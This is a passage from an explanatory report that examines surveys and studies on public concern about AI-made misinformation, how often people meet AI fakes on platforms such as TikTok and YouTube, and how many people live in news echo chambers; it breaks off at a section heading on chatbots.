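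Concern also varies by political party. In YouGov's September 2026 poll, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans. These answers cover every kind of risk, and USC found that job loss was the dominant fear about AI, so the party gap for misinformation alone could be wider or narrower. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64% of Americans hold that view, which is also not specific to misinformation.

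The party gap fits a pattern in whom Americans trust. USC analysed which institutions people tend to trust together and found two groups. One consisted of universities, the press, television news, news websites and the Democratic Party. The other included AI tools, YouTube, TikTok, X, large companies and the Republican Party. A Republican who trusts AI tools more than newspapers may well see less danger in those tools. In Spain, however, concern about fake news has been rising among right-leaning voters and men, two groups that used to report less of it.

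USC describes Americans who are sceptical of AI as older on average. Yan and colleagues also found more concern among older people, but the difference was small enough to have arisen by chance. People in manual and service jobs were more likely to expect harm from AI in the USC survey, but occupation did little to distinguish sceptics from enthusiasts once the researchers accounted for other differences.

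Yan and colleagues looked most closely at media use. They wanted to know whether people's worry came from using AI or from hearing about it, and they expected people with more experience of the tools to be less afraid. About a third of their sample had used ChatGPT, the image generator DALL-E or a similar tool. These users were about as likely to be concerned as non-users.

Exposure to news about AI was a better predictor of concern. Yan and colleagues measured how often people came across such news on a seven-step scale from "never" to "several times an hour". Each step up the scale was associated with 1.28 times the odds of being concerned. For example, if 80% of a group are concerned, the odds are 4 to 1 (four concerned people for each one who is not). In a group one step higher, the odds would be 5.12 to 1, which means about 84% would be concerned.

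Television stood out among the sources of AI news. People who got AI news from television had 1.47 times the odds of being concerned as those who did not (plausible range 1.03 to 2.11). In a group where 80% would otherwise be concerned, this would mean about 85%, though the share could plausibly be anywhere from just over 80% to about 89%. The association was strongest among people aged 65 and over.

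Television was the only one of seven sources with a statistically significant association with anxiety, but the results don't support the conclusion that television makes people anxious and newspapers do not. The estimate for print was almost as large, with odds about 1.43 times as high, and a non-significant result does not show that there was no association. When researchers test seven sources at once, there is also a fair chance that one will reach significance by luck.

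Even a solid association wouldn't show whether television reports about deepfakes frightened viewers or whether people who were already frightened paid more attention to the reports. Yan and colleagues didn't measure whether television coverage of AI was negative, and they relied on people's own accounts of what they watched. Their quota sample had too few people over 65, the group in which the television result was strongest.

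USC's results from more than two years later were different. How much news people consumed and how familiar they were with AI only weakly predicted whether they thought AI increased misinformation. Their general opinion of AI was a much better predictor. People who felt uneasy about the growing use of AI or thought it was bad for society were more likely to say it increased misinformation, while those who thought it improved journalism were less likely to.

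One possible reason for the difference is that AI had become ordinary. In August 2023, most people knew about AI mainly from the news. By December 2025, 52% of American adults had used it for work or study and 96% had heard of it, so how often they saw news about it may have mattered less. Another possible reason is that USC asked about news in general, while Yan and colleagues asked about news on AI. Using a low opinion of AI to explain the belief that AI spreads falsehoods is also somewhat circular, because that belief is a good reason to have a low opinion of AI.

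### The belief that other people are gullible

Many people who think misinformation is a serious threat do not feel threatened themselves, because they believe others are more easily misled. Psychologists call this belief third-person perception. In a 2016 Pew Research Center survey, for example, 88% of Americans said that fake news had caused confusion about current events, but 84% were very or somewhat confident that they could recognise it.

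These two figures are consistent. Even if 84% of adults really could recognise fake news, the other 16% would amount to about 40 million Americans, enough to cause plenty of confusion. Many of the 84% had probably never tested their ability, so their confidence is weak evidence that they have it.

Altay and Acerbi (2023), in *People Believe Misinformation Is a Threat Because They Assume Others Are Gullible*, tested whether the belief that others are gullible helps explain public alarm about misinformation. In February 2022 they recruited about 300 people in Britain and about 300 in the United States through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They measured how dangerous participants thought misinformation was with three questions from earlier surveys: how much of a problem made-up news was in the country (from Pew), whether false or misleading news was a problem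 for democracy (from the European Commission), and how much of a threat "fake news" was to society.

Participants also rated how well they, their friends and family, and people in general could spot misinformation. The gap between a participant's ratings of themselves and of people in general is a measure of third-person perception. Someone who rates themselves 6 out of 7 and people in general 2 has a gap of 4, while someone who rates everyone 6 has no gap, despite being just as confident in themselves.

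Altay and Acerbi compared this gap with several other possible explanations for alarm:

| Possible explanation | Example of a statement participants rated | Link with perceived danger |
|---|---|---|
| Others are more easily misled than oneself | Ratings of one's own and others' ability to spot misinformation | The strongest and most reliable |
| Society's problems have simple causes and solutions | "With the right policies, most problems in society are easy to solve" | Weak but consistent |
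| New technology is harmful | Fear that technology will make humans obsolete | Weak and inconsistent |
| The world is dangerous | Chaos and anarchy could erupt any day now | Weak and inconsistent |

A wider gap was linked to greater alarm, especially when people were judging the general public rather than friends and family. The old story that Orson Welles caused mass hysteria in 1938 with a radio play about a Martian invasion fits this pattern. Altay and Acerbi cite it as an unfounded claim that people found easy to believe, probably because they were suspicious of new technology and had a low opinion of other people's judgement.

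USC found that Americans who thought they could identify AI-made content were less likely to think that AI increases misinformation. This does not contradict Altay and Acerbi's main result, because USC asked how good people thought they were, while that result concerns how much better they thought they were than others. Of two people who rate their own ability at 6, the one who rates strangers at 2 would be more likely to be alarmed than the one who rates everyone at 6.

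Altay and Acerbi's findings are limited because all three of their questions about danger concerned the threat of misinformation to the country, democracy or society, rather than to the respondent. Society consists mostly of distant strangers, so a link between answers to these questions and opinions about distant strangers is hardly surprising. A question about respondents' own savings or health might have produced a different result.

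An association also can't show which belief came first. Altay and Acerbi suggest that seeing others as gullible makes misinformation look dangerous, but someone who reads every week that misinformation is wrecking democracy may reasonably infer that other people are falling for it. The participants were also younger and better educated than the general public. They answered before ChatGPT existed, so the same pattern may not hold for AI-made video, which people may not trust even themselves to detect.

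In a second survey, again with about 300 people in each country, Altay and Acerbi showed participants alarmist headlines about misinformation. Participants who were more worried about misinformation were more willing to like and share them. If people do the same on real platforms, the most worried users will spread the most alarming accounts of the problem, and other users will hear about misinformation from them more often than they encounter it themselves. That would raise public concern even if the amount of misinformation did not increase.

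### How the wording changes the result

Much of the difference between surveys comes from what counts as concern. The figures for three of them are far apart even though each is an accurate report of what people answered:

| Survey | Subject | Answer that counts as concern | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters Institute, 2026 | What is real and fake online | Agreeing that one is concerned | 62% |
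| AP-NORC, 2026 | AI's impact on how one gets information | More concerned than excited | 47% |
| Yan and colleagues, 2023 | AI misinformation in an election | Somewhat or very concerned | 83% |
| Yan and colleagues, 2023 | AI misinformation in an election | Very concerned only | 45% |

The last two rows come from the same people answering the same question, but one also counts those who were "somewhat concerned", which nearly doubles the result. People who chose that answer may worry deeply about the future of democracy or may just feel that "not concerned at all" would sound irresponsible, and a single total doesn't distinguish between them.

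The agree/disagree format of the Reuters Institute's question is also prone to what survey researchers call acquiescence. Some people tend to agree with any statement, out of politeness or because agreeing takes less thought than finding a reason to object. A person who has never thought about fakes may agree that they are concerned about them, and might equally have agreed that they can usually tell what is real. One remedy is to include statements with the opposite meaning. Altay and Acerbi did so in some of their scales, for example by asking people whether they agreed that "We do not live in a dangerous world".

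Acquiescence affects levels more than trends. If it adds 10 points to the result every year, the true figure for 2026 would be 52% rather than 62%, but the rise since 2025 would still be 4 points. This is a reason to take the increase in Western Europe more seriously than the exact figure for any one country.

It is also unclear what people mean when they say they worry about "fake news". Some mean invented stories, while others mean biased reporting or politicians' lies. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, notes that about a third of respondents to the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey named news media and journalists as a major misinformation threat. A man who thinks the national broadcaster is lying and a woman who thinks he has watched too many conspiracy videos could both agree with the statement about real and fake news, because each thinks the other is misinformed.

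Journalists sometimes change the meaning further when they summarise a result. The Olive Press reported that three quarters of Spaniards had come to doubt what they read online, although the 74% had said they were concerned about fakes. GIJN described the 58% in 2025 as people who felt it was getting harder to tell truth from lies. These are three separate opinions, since a careful reader may be concerned about fakes in general but have few doubts about the websites she reads and find fakes no harder to recognise than last year.

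None of these results shows how many people believe that they live in an echo chamber, or that AI-made misinformation has lowered their own quality of life. The closest is USC's finding that a substantial share of Americans expect AI-generated content to make public debate more polarised, but polarisation can come from hearing too much from the other side as well as too little. The surveys establish that many people worry about fakes and about AI, but they are much weaker evidence that the public believes the claims about echo chambers and well-being. Academic research has not filled this gap either. The topics that Biały and colleagues use to sort their 251 studies include health care, security, education and driverless cars, but not news or misinformation.

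Concern is also a poor guide to harm. Altay and Acerbi cite international research that found no relationship between how much people in a country feared misinformation and how common it was there. They also cite surveys in which people around the world, on average, worried more about misinformation than about online fraud, which takes money from identifiable victims. People can also worry too little. A viewer who believes the fake doctor selling menopause supplements has no reason to be concerned about the video, so a survey would count that viewer as unconcerned.

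## How much AI-made misinformation people meet

Researchers can ask people in surveys how much AI-made misinformation they have seen, or count it in samples of posts. Neither method has yet shown how many AI-made falsehoods an ordinary user sees in a week.

### What people report

Rafferty reports that 43% of voters in the October 2026 Scripps News/Talker Research poll said AI ads had fooled them during the campaign. An earlier version of the story, published the same day, gave a lower figure in its headline, *40% of voters say they've been fooled by AI ads this campaign* (Rafferty, 2026), so the share is better given as "about two in five".

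A share of voters is not a share of ads. Suppose that one campaign ad in 100 is an AI fake that fools the viewer. For a voter who sees 56 ads, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − 0.99^56 ≈ 0.43.

So 43% of voters could be right about having fallen for an AI ad even if 99% of the ads they saw fooled nobody.

People probably can't know whether AI-made fakes have fooled them, though, because they can report only the fakes they later found out about. Others may wrongly suspect that a genuine clip of a candidate stumbling over a word is fake. "Fooled" is also ambiguous. One voter may have mistaken an AI-drawn crowd in an otherwise accurate ad for a photograph, while another may have believed an invented story about a candidate's taxes.

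To report AI-made misinformation correctly, a person has to judge both that an item was false and that AI made it. A real photograph of a flood with the wrong date in the caption meets only the first condition. Small errors in these judgements can distort the total. Suppose someone sees 100 posts, of which 5 are AI-made and false. If they recognise 3 of those 5 and wrongly suspect 10% of the other 95, they would report about 12 fakes, more than twice the true number. Someone who also recognised 3 but wrongly suspected only 1% of the others would report about 4. These rates are invented, but they show how two people with identical feeds could report numbers that differ threefold.

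People's opinion of their own skill at spotting AI content may also affect their answers. *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes software that tests draft surveys on 50 simulated respondents, all played by a language model, and checks the model's reasoning for signs that they understood a question differently from one another. One draft asked how often in the past 30 days people thought they had encountered content created or substantially modified using AI. Two simulated respondents based their answers on how well they expected to identify such content, not on what had been in their feeds. One who knew little about AI expected to be bad at it and answered "Rarely", while another who knew a lot expected to notice more and answered "Often".

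The software suggests asking about content that people "believed" was AI-made, "whether or not you could be certain". This makes it clearer that the question measures perceived exposure, but the answers still don't measure actual exposure. Because no real people answered, the exercise can't show how common this reasoning is. Hazra and colleagues argue that a question with several incompatible readings is defective no matter who thought of them. This is a good reason to distrust the question, but it can't be used to correct published poll results.

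Polls by companies that sell deepfake detectors or scam filters need particular caution. These companies can use alarming results as advertising and choose not to publish dull ones. Their questions may also be very broad. If a poll asks whether respondents or anyone they know have ever come across a deepfake, a large majority could say yes because of a single famous fake.

### What British fact-checkers found

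Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues studied Full Fact's work, so their data come from professional fact-checkers rather than viewers' memories. They examined 112 fact checks published between January 2025 and March 2026, covering 66 videos and 46 still images. AI was suspected in the visuals alone in 26 of the videos, in the sound alone in 21, and in both in 19. Politics was a topic in 71 of the 112 fact checks and health in 10.

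Even professionals often couldn't tell whether AI was involved. They gave unequivocal verdicts in 33 cases and wrote "almost certainly" or similar in 13. In the rest, they used weaker wording or didn't assess the likelihood. Their most common evidence was a glitch, such as a soldier with three hands, which they found in 68 items. Another 13 items had a Google watermark that only a special detection tool could reveal. Fake voices were especially difficult to identify because a skilled human impersonator can sound much the same. Survey respondents have far less evidence to judge by when they try to remember a video from three weeks ago.

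The researchers judged 94 of the items substantively false or misleading and 18 only narrowly inaccurate, although their breakdown of harmless items lists 17 of the latter. They then applied their harm model, which considers 14 points of evidence, including the size of the audience, its replies, and whether the claim fits a false story already in circulation. Earlier research must also show that similar claims have contributed to similar harm. Two of the fakes show how the tests work:

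| Test | Image of masked men with axes in a Birmingham hospital | Image of Dubai's Burj Khalifa tower on fire after an Iranian attack |
|---|---|---|
| Is it substantively false? | Yes, there was no such incident | Yes, there was no such fire |
| Could acting on it matter? | Yes, it could trigger violence or help people justify it | Yes, for people near the tower |
| Do enough people believe it? | Yes, it caused outrage and a sense of threat | Some people abroad did, but people in Dubai knew it was false |
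| Can believers act on it, and might they want to? | Yes | No, those who believed it were too far away |
| Result | Potential for specific harm | Little or no potential |

Captions described the men in the hospital as a "migrant mob", and the image had more than 1.7 million views. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues cite research on the 2024 British riots and mob killings in India, in which false reports of a threat from outsiders contributed to violence. They did not find that the hospital image had led to an attack. It was one of 46 items with the potential to contribute to specific harm, while the Burj Khalifa image was among the 66 with little or no such potential.

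View counts were a poor guide to potential harm. More than half of the items with at least a million views had little or no potential to cause harm. A fake video of the Conservative MP George Freeman defecting to another party had only about 2,000 views but still came up at Prime Minister's Questions in Parliament.

Financial losses are much easier to verify than changes in political attitudes. A bank statement can show that someone lost money to a fake Martin Lewis article, but no comparable record shows how much a fake announcement by Keir Starmer added to a voter's distrust. The 46 items had 78 potential consequences, 39 of which would affect a large part of society, for example by changing political attitudes. The researchers also relied on audience replies to judge whether people believed the items, and people who comment may differ from those who don't. Doctoral researchers at the University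 of Wisconsin–Madison, who assessed the model independently, warned that such complex judgements could be inconsistent. The British team reviewed its findings against a common standard to reduce this inconsistency.

### Why fact checks cannot give a rate

Of the 112 AI fakes in the study, 46 (41%) were potentially harmful, but the study doesn't show that this share holds for AI fakes in general. Full Fact chooses claims partly because they are spreading widely or could damage people's lives, so harmful ones are probably overrepresented. Its choices also lean towards Facebook and Instagram, because users there can flag posts for checking.

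Editors' choices about which claims to check also affect the 24% of Full Fact's checks that involved confirmed or suspected AI. If editors became more interested in AI, that percentage would rise even if nothing changed online. The 33 confirmed cases alone are about 7% of all the checks.

Calculating an exposure rate requires the total number of posts that people saw, true and false, which fact-check archives don't record. Full Fact published about 470 checks in 15 months, if 112 items were 24% of the total. *SILC* (2026), a study of how to deliver short videos efficiently, collected viewing histories from 100 paid TikTok users, who had seen an average of 332 videos a day. At that rate, one user would see 470 videos in less than two days.

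Larger archives have the same limitation. On X, users can attach explanatory "Community Notes" to misleading posts, and *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (2025) used 82,076 posts with notes that other users had found helpful. This collection leaves out misleading posts that nobody noticed and the ordinary posts needed to calculate what share of all posts are misleading.

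AI-made fakes may also be harder to catch, which would lead an archive to undercount them. According to *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026), AI-made videos on X got their first note after 11.3 hours, compared with 9.1 hours for other videos, and got fewer notes. However, users were more likely to agree about the notes they did get. If AI improves until its fakes have no visible glitches, fewer of them could end up in such archives even as people see more of them.

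### Counts from samples of posts

Researchers can estimate exposure directly only by sampling posts according to how many people see them. The closest attempt is *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026), by the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback and its partners. They asked six platforms for random samples of posts, but only LinkedIn supplied one. For the other platforms, they searched for about 100 keywords in each of four languages, covering the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. They collected about 3.3 million posts from October 2025 in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain.

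From these the researchers drew 500 posts per platform in each country, weighted by views. A video with a million views was therefore 100 times as likely to enter the sample as one with 10,000. Fact-checkers classified the posts, and the researchers calculated the prevalence of misinformation as

false posts / (false posts + credible posts + unverifiable posts).

Unverifiable posts were mostly opinion and personal experience. For each false post, the fact-checkers also recorded whether it contained AI-made images or video. Multiplying the prevalence of misinformation by the AI-made share of false posts gives a rough estimate of the share of all posts that were both false and AI-made. For TikTok, this is 25% × 24% = 6%.

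| Platform | Posts that were false | False posts that were AI-made | Posts that were both |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 25.0% | 24% | 6.0% |
| YouTube | 12.3% | 19% | 2.3% |
| Facebook | 14.9% | 7% | 1.0% |
| X | 10.6% | 4.4% | 0.5% |
| Instagram | 7.7% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| LinkedIn | 1.0% | None found | None found |

At these rates, someone who saw 200 posts a week on these subjects would see about 12 AI-made falsehoods a week if all the posts were on TikTok, about 5 if they were on YouTube, and one every two or three weeks if they were on Instagram. The earlier estimate of consequential false beliefs assumed that 2% of the 200 news items a person sees each week are AI-made and false. That is close to YouTube's rate but well below TikTok's. Instagram's rate is especially uncertain because it is based on at most about four posts in the sample.

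These percentages apply only to posts on the chosen subjects. Science Feedback excluded entertainment, sport and ordinary recipes, which may fill most of a person's feed. Suppose a TikTok user watches 332 videos a day, like the average volunteer in *SILC*. If one video in 10 were about the chosen subjects, the user would see about two AI-made falsehoods a day. If it were one in 100, they would see about one every five days. Science Feedback's data can't show which share is closer to the truth.

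The denominator also leaves out abusive posts and "borderline" ones, which support a misleading story without stating an outright falsehood. Including them would reduce TikTok's 6% to about 4.5%.

The choice of keywords probably makes misinformation look more common than it is. Half of the terms were neutral, such as "migrants", but the other half were ambiguous or typical of false claims, such as "climate scam". Fact-checkers were told to drop a term from the second half if its first 20 search results contained no viral misinformation. The published margin of error for TikTok's 25%, from 22.6% to 27.5%, accounts for sampling error and disagreement between fact-checkers, but not for the choice of keywords.

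Other features of the method make AI-made misinformation look rarer. The fact-checkers did not try to identify AI-written text, which could matter a great deal on X and LinkedIn. They would also have missed any AI-made image good enough to fool them. Only 16.5% of the AI-made false posts had a visible label to help viewers recognise them.

AI may have little to do with why a post containing AI-made pictures is false. In one YouTube video in the sample, an invented doctor named Isabela Navarro, with a white coat and fake diplomas, claims that honey raises testosterone in humans. A real person could have filmed the same claim on a phone. AI made the speaker look like a medical authority and may have made the video cheaper to produce.

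Health accounted for 57% of AI-made misinformation on TikTok and 61% on YouTube, but it was a topic in only 9% of Full Fact's items, where politics dominated. The comparison is rough because the countries and search terms differ, but it suggests that someone who learned about AI fakes only from fact checks might overestimate how many are about politics rather than health.

### How much content is AI-made, true or false

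Audits of AI-made content as a whole produce much higher figures. *The TikTok AI Slop Report*, by Kapwing, which makes video-editing tools, looked at the first 500 videos that TikTok showed to a new account and classed 294 (59%) as "AI slop". A similar test on YouTube Shorts found 104 out of 500 (21%). According to Net Influencer, a trade publication, the definition covered videos with obvious AI visuals and low-quality compilations with AI scripts and voiceovers. A compilation of real goals from sports matches with AI commentary could therefore count, even if the commentary was accurate.

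Kapwing tested one new account on each platform, so its 500 videos are much weaker evidence than 500 videos from 500 users. A platform has almost no data on a new user, so it shows them broadly popular videos. An account used for three years to watch football and gardening videos might be shown much less slop, or much more.

*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) examined search results. About 25% of the top 30 results on TikTok in Spain, Germany and Poland contained AI-made imagery, compared with about 4.9% on Instagram. More than 80% of this imagery looked photorealistic. Search results may differ from what appears in people's feeds.

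The main estimates for TikTok are easy to confuse, because three of them are close to a quarter:

| Source | What the researchers counted | Denominator | Result for TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kapwing | "AI slop", true or false | First 500 videos on one new account | 59% |
| *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* | AI-made imagery, true or false | Top 30 search results in three countries | About 25% |
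| Science Feedback | False posts, AI-made or not | Posts on five subjects in four countries, weighted by views | 25% |
| Science Feedback | AI-made posts | False posts in the same sample | 24% |
| Science Feedback, by multiplication | Posts both AI-made and false | Posts on the same five subjects, weighted by views | About 6% |

Only the search study comes close to supporting a headline like "a quarter of TikTok is AI", though any of the middle three rows could lead to one. The last row is the most relevant to the popular claim about misinformation, and its figure is about a tenth of Kapwing's.

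### Whether a few people see most of it

An average doesn't show how exposure is spread among users. TikTok's 6% could mean that AI-made falsehoods make up 6% of what each user sees on these subjects. It could also mean 42% for one user in ten and 2% for the other nine, if they all watch equal numbers of videos:

0.1 × 42% + 0.9 × 2% = 6%.

A sample weighted by views would give the same result whether many people each saw a little AI-made misinformation or a few people saw most of it, because it doesn't link views to viewers. In the second case, most people would have little to worry about, but a minority would have a serious problem.

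Exposure to older kinds of misinformation was heavily concentrated among a small number of people. Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign mostly reached a tiny group of users, and Simon, Altay and Mercier described a small, active minority who sought out falsehoods. The counts of AI-made content above did not track individual users, so they cannot show whether exposure to AI fakes is also concentrated.

People's exposure to misinformation may change somewhat because TikTok chooses videos for its users, whereas people who sought out falehoods had to visit particular websites or follow particular accounts. The first video TikTok showed Kapwing's new account was low-quality and AI-made, though the account had given no sign of wanting it. TikTok also adjusts its choices to what people watch, so someone who watches a video of a fake doctor to the end may receive many more videos about miracle cures, while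 someone who swipes past may see hardly any.

A few videos can get most of the views even when those views are spread across many people. In *SILC*, play counts followed a Pareto distribution, in which a small share of videos accounts for a large share of plays. One popular fake could reach millions of people who see no other fakes that month, while thousands of obscure ones circulate among a small group of enthusiasts.

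Viewing histories like those in *SILC* could show how much AI-made misinformation people see if researchers collected them from a random sample of users and had fact-checkers classify some of each person's videos. The 100 volunteers in *SILC* were not a random sample. They were regular TikTok users who shared their histories for $15, and about two thirds were women. Their histories contained 3.9 million different videos, but the researchers could retrieve details for only 2.65 million, partly because some had been deleted or removed. If fakes disappear more often than other videos, a study of the surviving videos would underestimate how many fakes people had seen.

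## How many people live in echo chambers

By most estimates, around 10% of people or less get their news from only one political side. Yet most published studies of echo chambers on social media report finding them. Both results can be right because researchers use "echo chamber" to mean either a cluster of like-minded accounts on one platform or a situation where all of a person's news comes from one side.

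### Why studies disagree

In a 2025 review in the *Journal of Computational Social Science*, Hartmann and colleagues sorted 129 studies by their results. Seventy-six supported the echo chamber hypothesis, 27 had mixed results and 26 gave it little or no support. These totals aren't a fair measure of the evidence, because they depend on which methods researchers use most.

Eighty-five of the 129 studies analysed social media data, mostly from Twitter (now X) or Facebook. Researchers typically draw a network in which each user is a point and each repost, follow or friendship is a line, then use a program to find clusters with many lines inside them and few leading out. If the members of a cluster share a political outlook, the researchers may call it an echo chamber. Studies like this often support the echo chamber hypothesis. Only 20 of the studies were surveys, and most of those asked about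 social media in general or about all the media people use. Research on people's overall media use tends not to find echo chambers.

An invented example shows how the two approaches can disagree about the same person. In one month Nadia, who is left-wing, reposts 20 political posts on X, 18 from left-wing accounts and 2 from right-wing ones. Her E–I index, the measure of cross-party ties that Larooij and Törnberg used in their simulation, is

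(2 − 18) / (2 + 18) = −0.8.

A researcher with only the X data would place her deep inside a left-wing cluster. But Nadia also listens to BBC radio on the way to work and reads her father's right-wing newspaper at weekends:

| Source | Left-leaning items | Right-leaning items | Mixed or neutral items |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 54 | 6 | 0 |
| BBC radio | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Her father's newspaper | 0 | 40 | 0 |
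| Total | 54 (27%) | 46 (23%) | 100 (50%) |

By the media-diet measure, she is not in an echo chamber. If she sold her car and stopped visiting her father, 90% of her remaining news would lean left, and the measure would place her in an echo chamber. Her E–I index would still be −0.8. Her neighbour watches a single partisan channel but never posts, and so wouldn't appear in the network.

*Retweeting patterns* is a recent network study with this limitation. *Retweeting patterns reveal partisan asymmetries in information sharing* (2026) examines Twitter during the 2020 US presidential election and links media accounts by how far their audiences overlap:

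people in both audiences / people in at least one of them.

If two newspapers each have an audience of 1,000 and 200 people belong to both, the overlap is 200 divided by the 1,800 people who read at least one of them, or about 0.11. The media accounts clustered by political leaning. The clustering is good evidence that left-wing and right-wing outlets had different followings on Twitter, but it doesn't show what those followers watched on television.

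Network results also depend on which connections researchers measure. One study in the review found separate camps among Catalan politicians when it mapped their parliamentary relations on Twitter, but not when it mapped their retweets. On Weibo, a Chinese platform, reposting pushed users apart while commenting brought them closer to agreement. Very active, partisan users leave more data than others, which can make a platform look more divided than it is for the average user.

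Media-diet studies have different weaknesses. People forget what they have read, and may exaggerate its variety because that sounds open-minded. Counting sources also doesn't measure how people react to them. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen defines an echo chamber as a group that has actively discredited outside voices. A member could read the other side's newspaper every morning and believe none of it. Hartmann and colleagues found that hardly any of the 129 studies used this definition.

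The choice of measure can even reverse a comparison. In one study in the review, American conservatives on Twitter were 3.8 times as likely as liberals to connect with their own side. But in *Data-Driven Modeling of U.S. Ideological Dynamics* (2025), which used Americans' descriptions of their own media diets, liberals reported mainly centrist and Democratic-leaning content, while conservatives reported a considerable amount of Democratic-leaning content too. The researchers call these data coarse, partly because the questions came at the end of a 25-minute survey. Still, conservatives could easily have more closed networks than liberals and also more mixed media diets, if much of the mainstream news they come across leans liberal.

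### Estimates by country and platform

The main sceptical account is the Reuters Institute's literature review *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation*. An echo chamber has to shut out opposing views, so data from a single platform cannot establish that someone is in one. The review therefore relies on surveys about all the news sources people use and on web tracking, in which volunteers let researchers record the sites they visit.

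| Country | Evidence | People with one-sided news |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Survey, 2020 | About 2% on the left and 5% on the right |
| United Kingdom | Web tracking, 2019 election | 2% of Labour voters and 4% of Conservative voters |
| Austria, Denmark, Germany, Norway, Spain | Survey, 2020 | Around 5% in most of them |
| United States | Survey, 2020 | More than 10% |
| Israel | Web tracking, 2013 election | 3% |

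The review describes the British figures as slightly lower than in most of the other countries, so the "around 5%" probably refers to each political side, not both together. The British total of 7% would be 3.5 million people in a country of 50 million adults.

The survey behind most of these figures counted only people whose sources all leaned the same way. Someone who spent two hours a day on partisan websites and looked at the BBC once a week would not count. A looser definition would produce higher numbers. In another British survey, around 10% said that on social media they almost never saw political content they disagreed with.

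People outside echo chambers don't necessarily hear both sides. In 2021 about a quarter of British internet users saw no online news in a typical week, and the median user had just one online news source. In all seven countries in the 2020 survey, people who regularly saw no online news far outnumbered those in echo chambers. All these estimates predate ChatGPT, so they can't show whether AI has changed these numbers.

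Platforms can be compared only roughly, because there are no comparable percentages for each one. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Facebook users tend to see more partisan news than Reddit users, with X in between. Reddit lets users customise their recommendations, which seems to bring in more varied views, though researchers found signs of an echo chamber in a men's rights forum there. One group of researchers tested recommendations with automated accounts and found that YouTube amplified extreme content while Reddit did not. Few studies cover TikTok, Instagram, WhatsApp or Telegram, which is a serious gap because TikTok had the highest rate of AI-made falsehoods in Science Feedback's samples.

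The Reuters Institute also found no support for filter bubbles. In most of the research it reviewed, people who used search engines and social media saw slightly more varied news than they would have found for themselves. A search might return an article from an unfamiliar newspaper, or someone looking at holiday photos on Facebook might come across a story about tax. Where echo chambers existed, it was mostly because a small partisan minority had chosen them.

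*Trap of Social Media Algorithms* (2025), a review of 30 studies relevant to young people, reaches the opposite conclusion. It reports that algorithms consistently amplify like-minded content and limit the range of views users see. The two reviews draw on different kinds of evidence. A third of the 30 studies were computational audits, which examine what a platform recommends, and another 17% were simulations. An audit can show that a platform recommends a narrow range of content, but not whether teenagers engage with it or hear other views at school. Only two of the 30 studies focused on Instagram or TikTok.

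### The Romanian filter bubble study

*Scroll. Like. Divide. The filter bubble effect on electoral perceptions* (Opariuc-Dan, Tasențe and Popescu, 2026) is a more recent attempt to measure filter bubbles. The researchers surveyed 451 Romanian Facebook users in March and April 2025, before an election. They shared the survey online, and 6,625 people opened it, but fewer than 7% finished. Those who finished were young, with an average age of about 33, and two thirds were women.

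Despite the title, the study did not measure anyone's view of a candidate or choice of party as an outcome. It measured how people described their own feeds, on four scales of eight statements each:

| Scale | Example of a statement |
|---|---|
| Awareness of the algorithm | "My choice to give 'Like' influences what I see next" |
| Perceived variety of sources | "I also get my information from outside Facebook" |
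| Like-minded content and confirmation bias | "I feel that opinions in the feed reinforce my existing beliefs" |
| Repeated interaction | "If a post gets no reactions, I delete or hide it" |

The researchers had planned a fifth scale, "Echo Chamber Exposure", but dropped it because its items didn't give consistent results. They also had no records of what Facebook showed people, so they couldn't tell whether someone who agreed that their feed reinforced their beliefs had a one-sided feed or was just unusually candid about a balanced one.

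A statistical program sorted the participants into three groups by age and scores. According to the study's abstract, the largest group consists of younger people who understand the algorithm well but also show strong confirmation bias. The study's own tables contradict this. The group with high scores on all four scales averages 1.98 SD above the mean for repeated interaction, while the other two average 0.08 above it and 0.32 below it. Averaged over everyone, these scores must come to about zero, and they do if the high-scoring group is the smallest, with 7% of participants:

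0.07 × 1.98 + 0.41 × 0.08 + 0.52 × (−0.32) ≈ 0.

If the high-scoring group made up 52%, everyone else would have to average more than 2 standard deviations below the mean. So the pattern that Opariuc-Dan and colleagues emphasise describes about 33 people.

They conclude that understanding the algorithm doesn't protect users, so transparency rules alone aren't enough. That may be true, but these 33 people also reported unusually varied sources. People who tend to agree with any statement would score high on all four scales. The survey also questioned people only once, so it can't rule out that people learn about algorithms because they notice their feeds becoming one-sided.

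### Whether people think they are in one

Many more people believe in bubbles than media-diet studies find living in them. The polling company Ipsos interviewed 19,243 people in 27 countries in the summer of 2018 for *Fake News, Filter Bubbles and Post-Truth are Other People's Problems…*. Of these, 65% thought the average person in their country lived in an internet bubble, connecting only with similar people and looking for opinions they already agreed with, but only 34% said this of themselves. Altay and Acerbi found a similar gap for misinformation, where people thought others were easier to fool than they were.

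In the United States, 77% of respondents thought other people lived in bubbles, compared with 44% in Japan. The gap between how people saw others and how they saw themselves was especially wide in Sweden, where 71% thought others lived in bubbles but only 23% thought they did themselves. Research on Swedish news habits, cited by the Reuters Institute, found that people who often read online news from one political side also tended to read more from the other.

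The 65% is the share of people who think the *average* person lives in a bubble, not an estimate of how many people do. If "bubble" means a completely one-sided news diet, they are wrong in every country in the table above. The 34% who described themselves this way also far exceed the measured share, but they may have answered accurately, because Ipsos asked about the people they connected with and the opinions they looked for, not about all their news. Nadia, for example, could truthfully say that she goes on X to find people who agree with her. The Reuters Institute notes that many people seek out news they agree with without avoiding the rest.

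In a 2016 survey across 26 countries, 57% of respondents feared that personalised news would make them miss challenging viewpoints or important information, according to a research blog's account of a talk by Neil Thurman (Snurb, 2018, *Public Perceptions of Filter Bubble Concerns*). Neither this survey nor the Ipsos survey compared respondents' answers with what they read, so neither can show whether the people who think they live in bubbles are the ones who do.

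### Chatbots as an echo chamber of one

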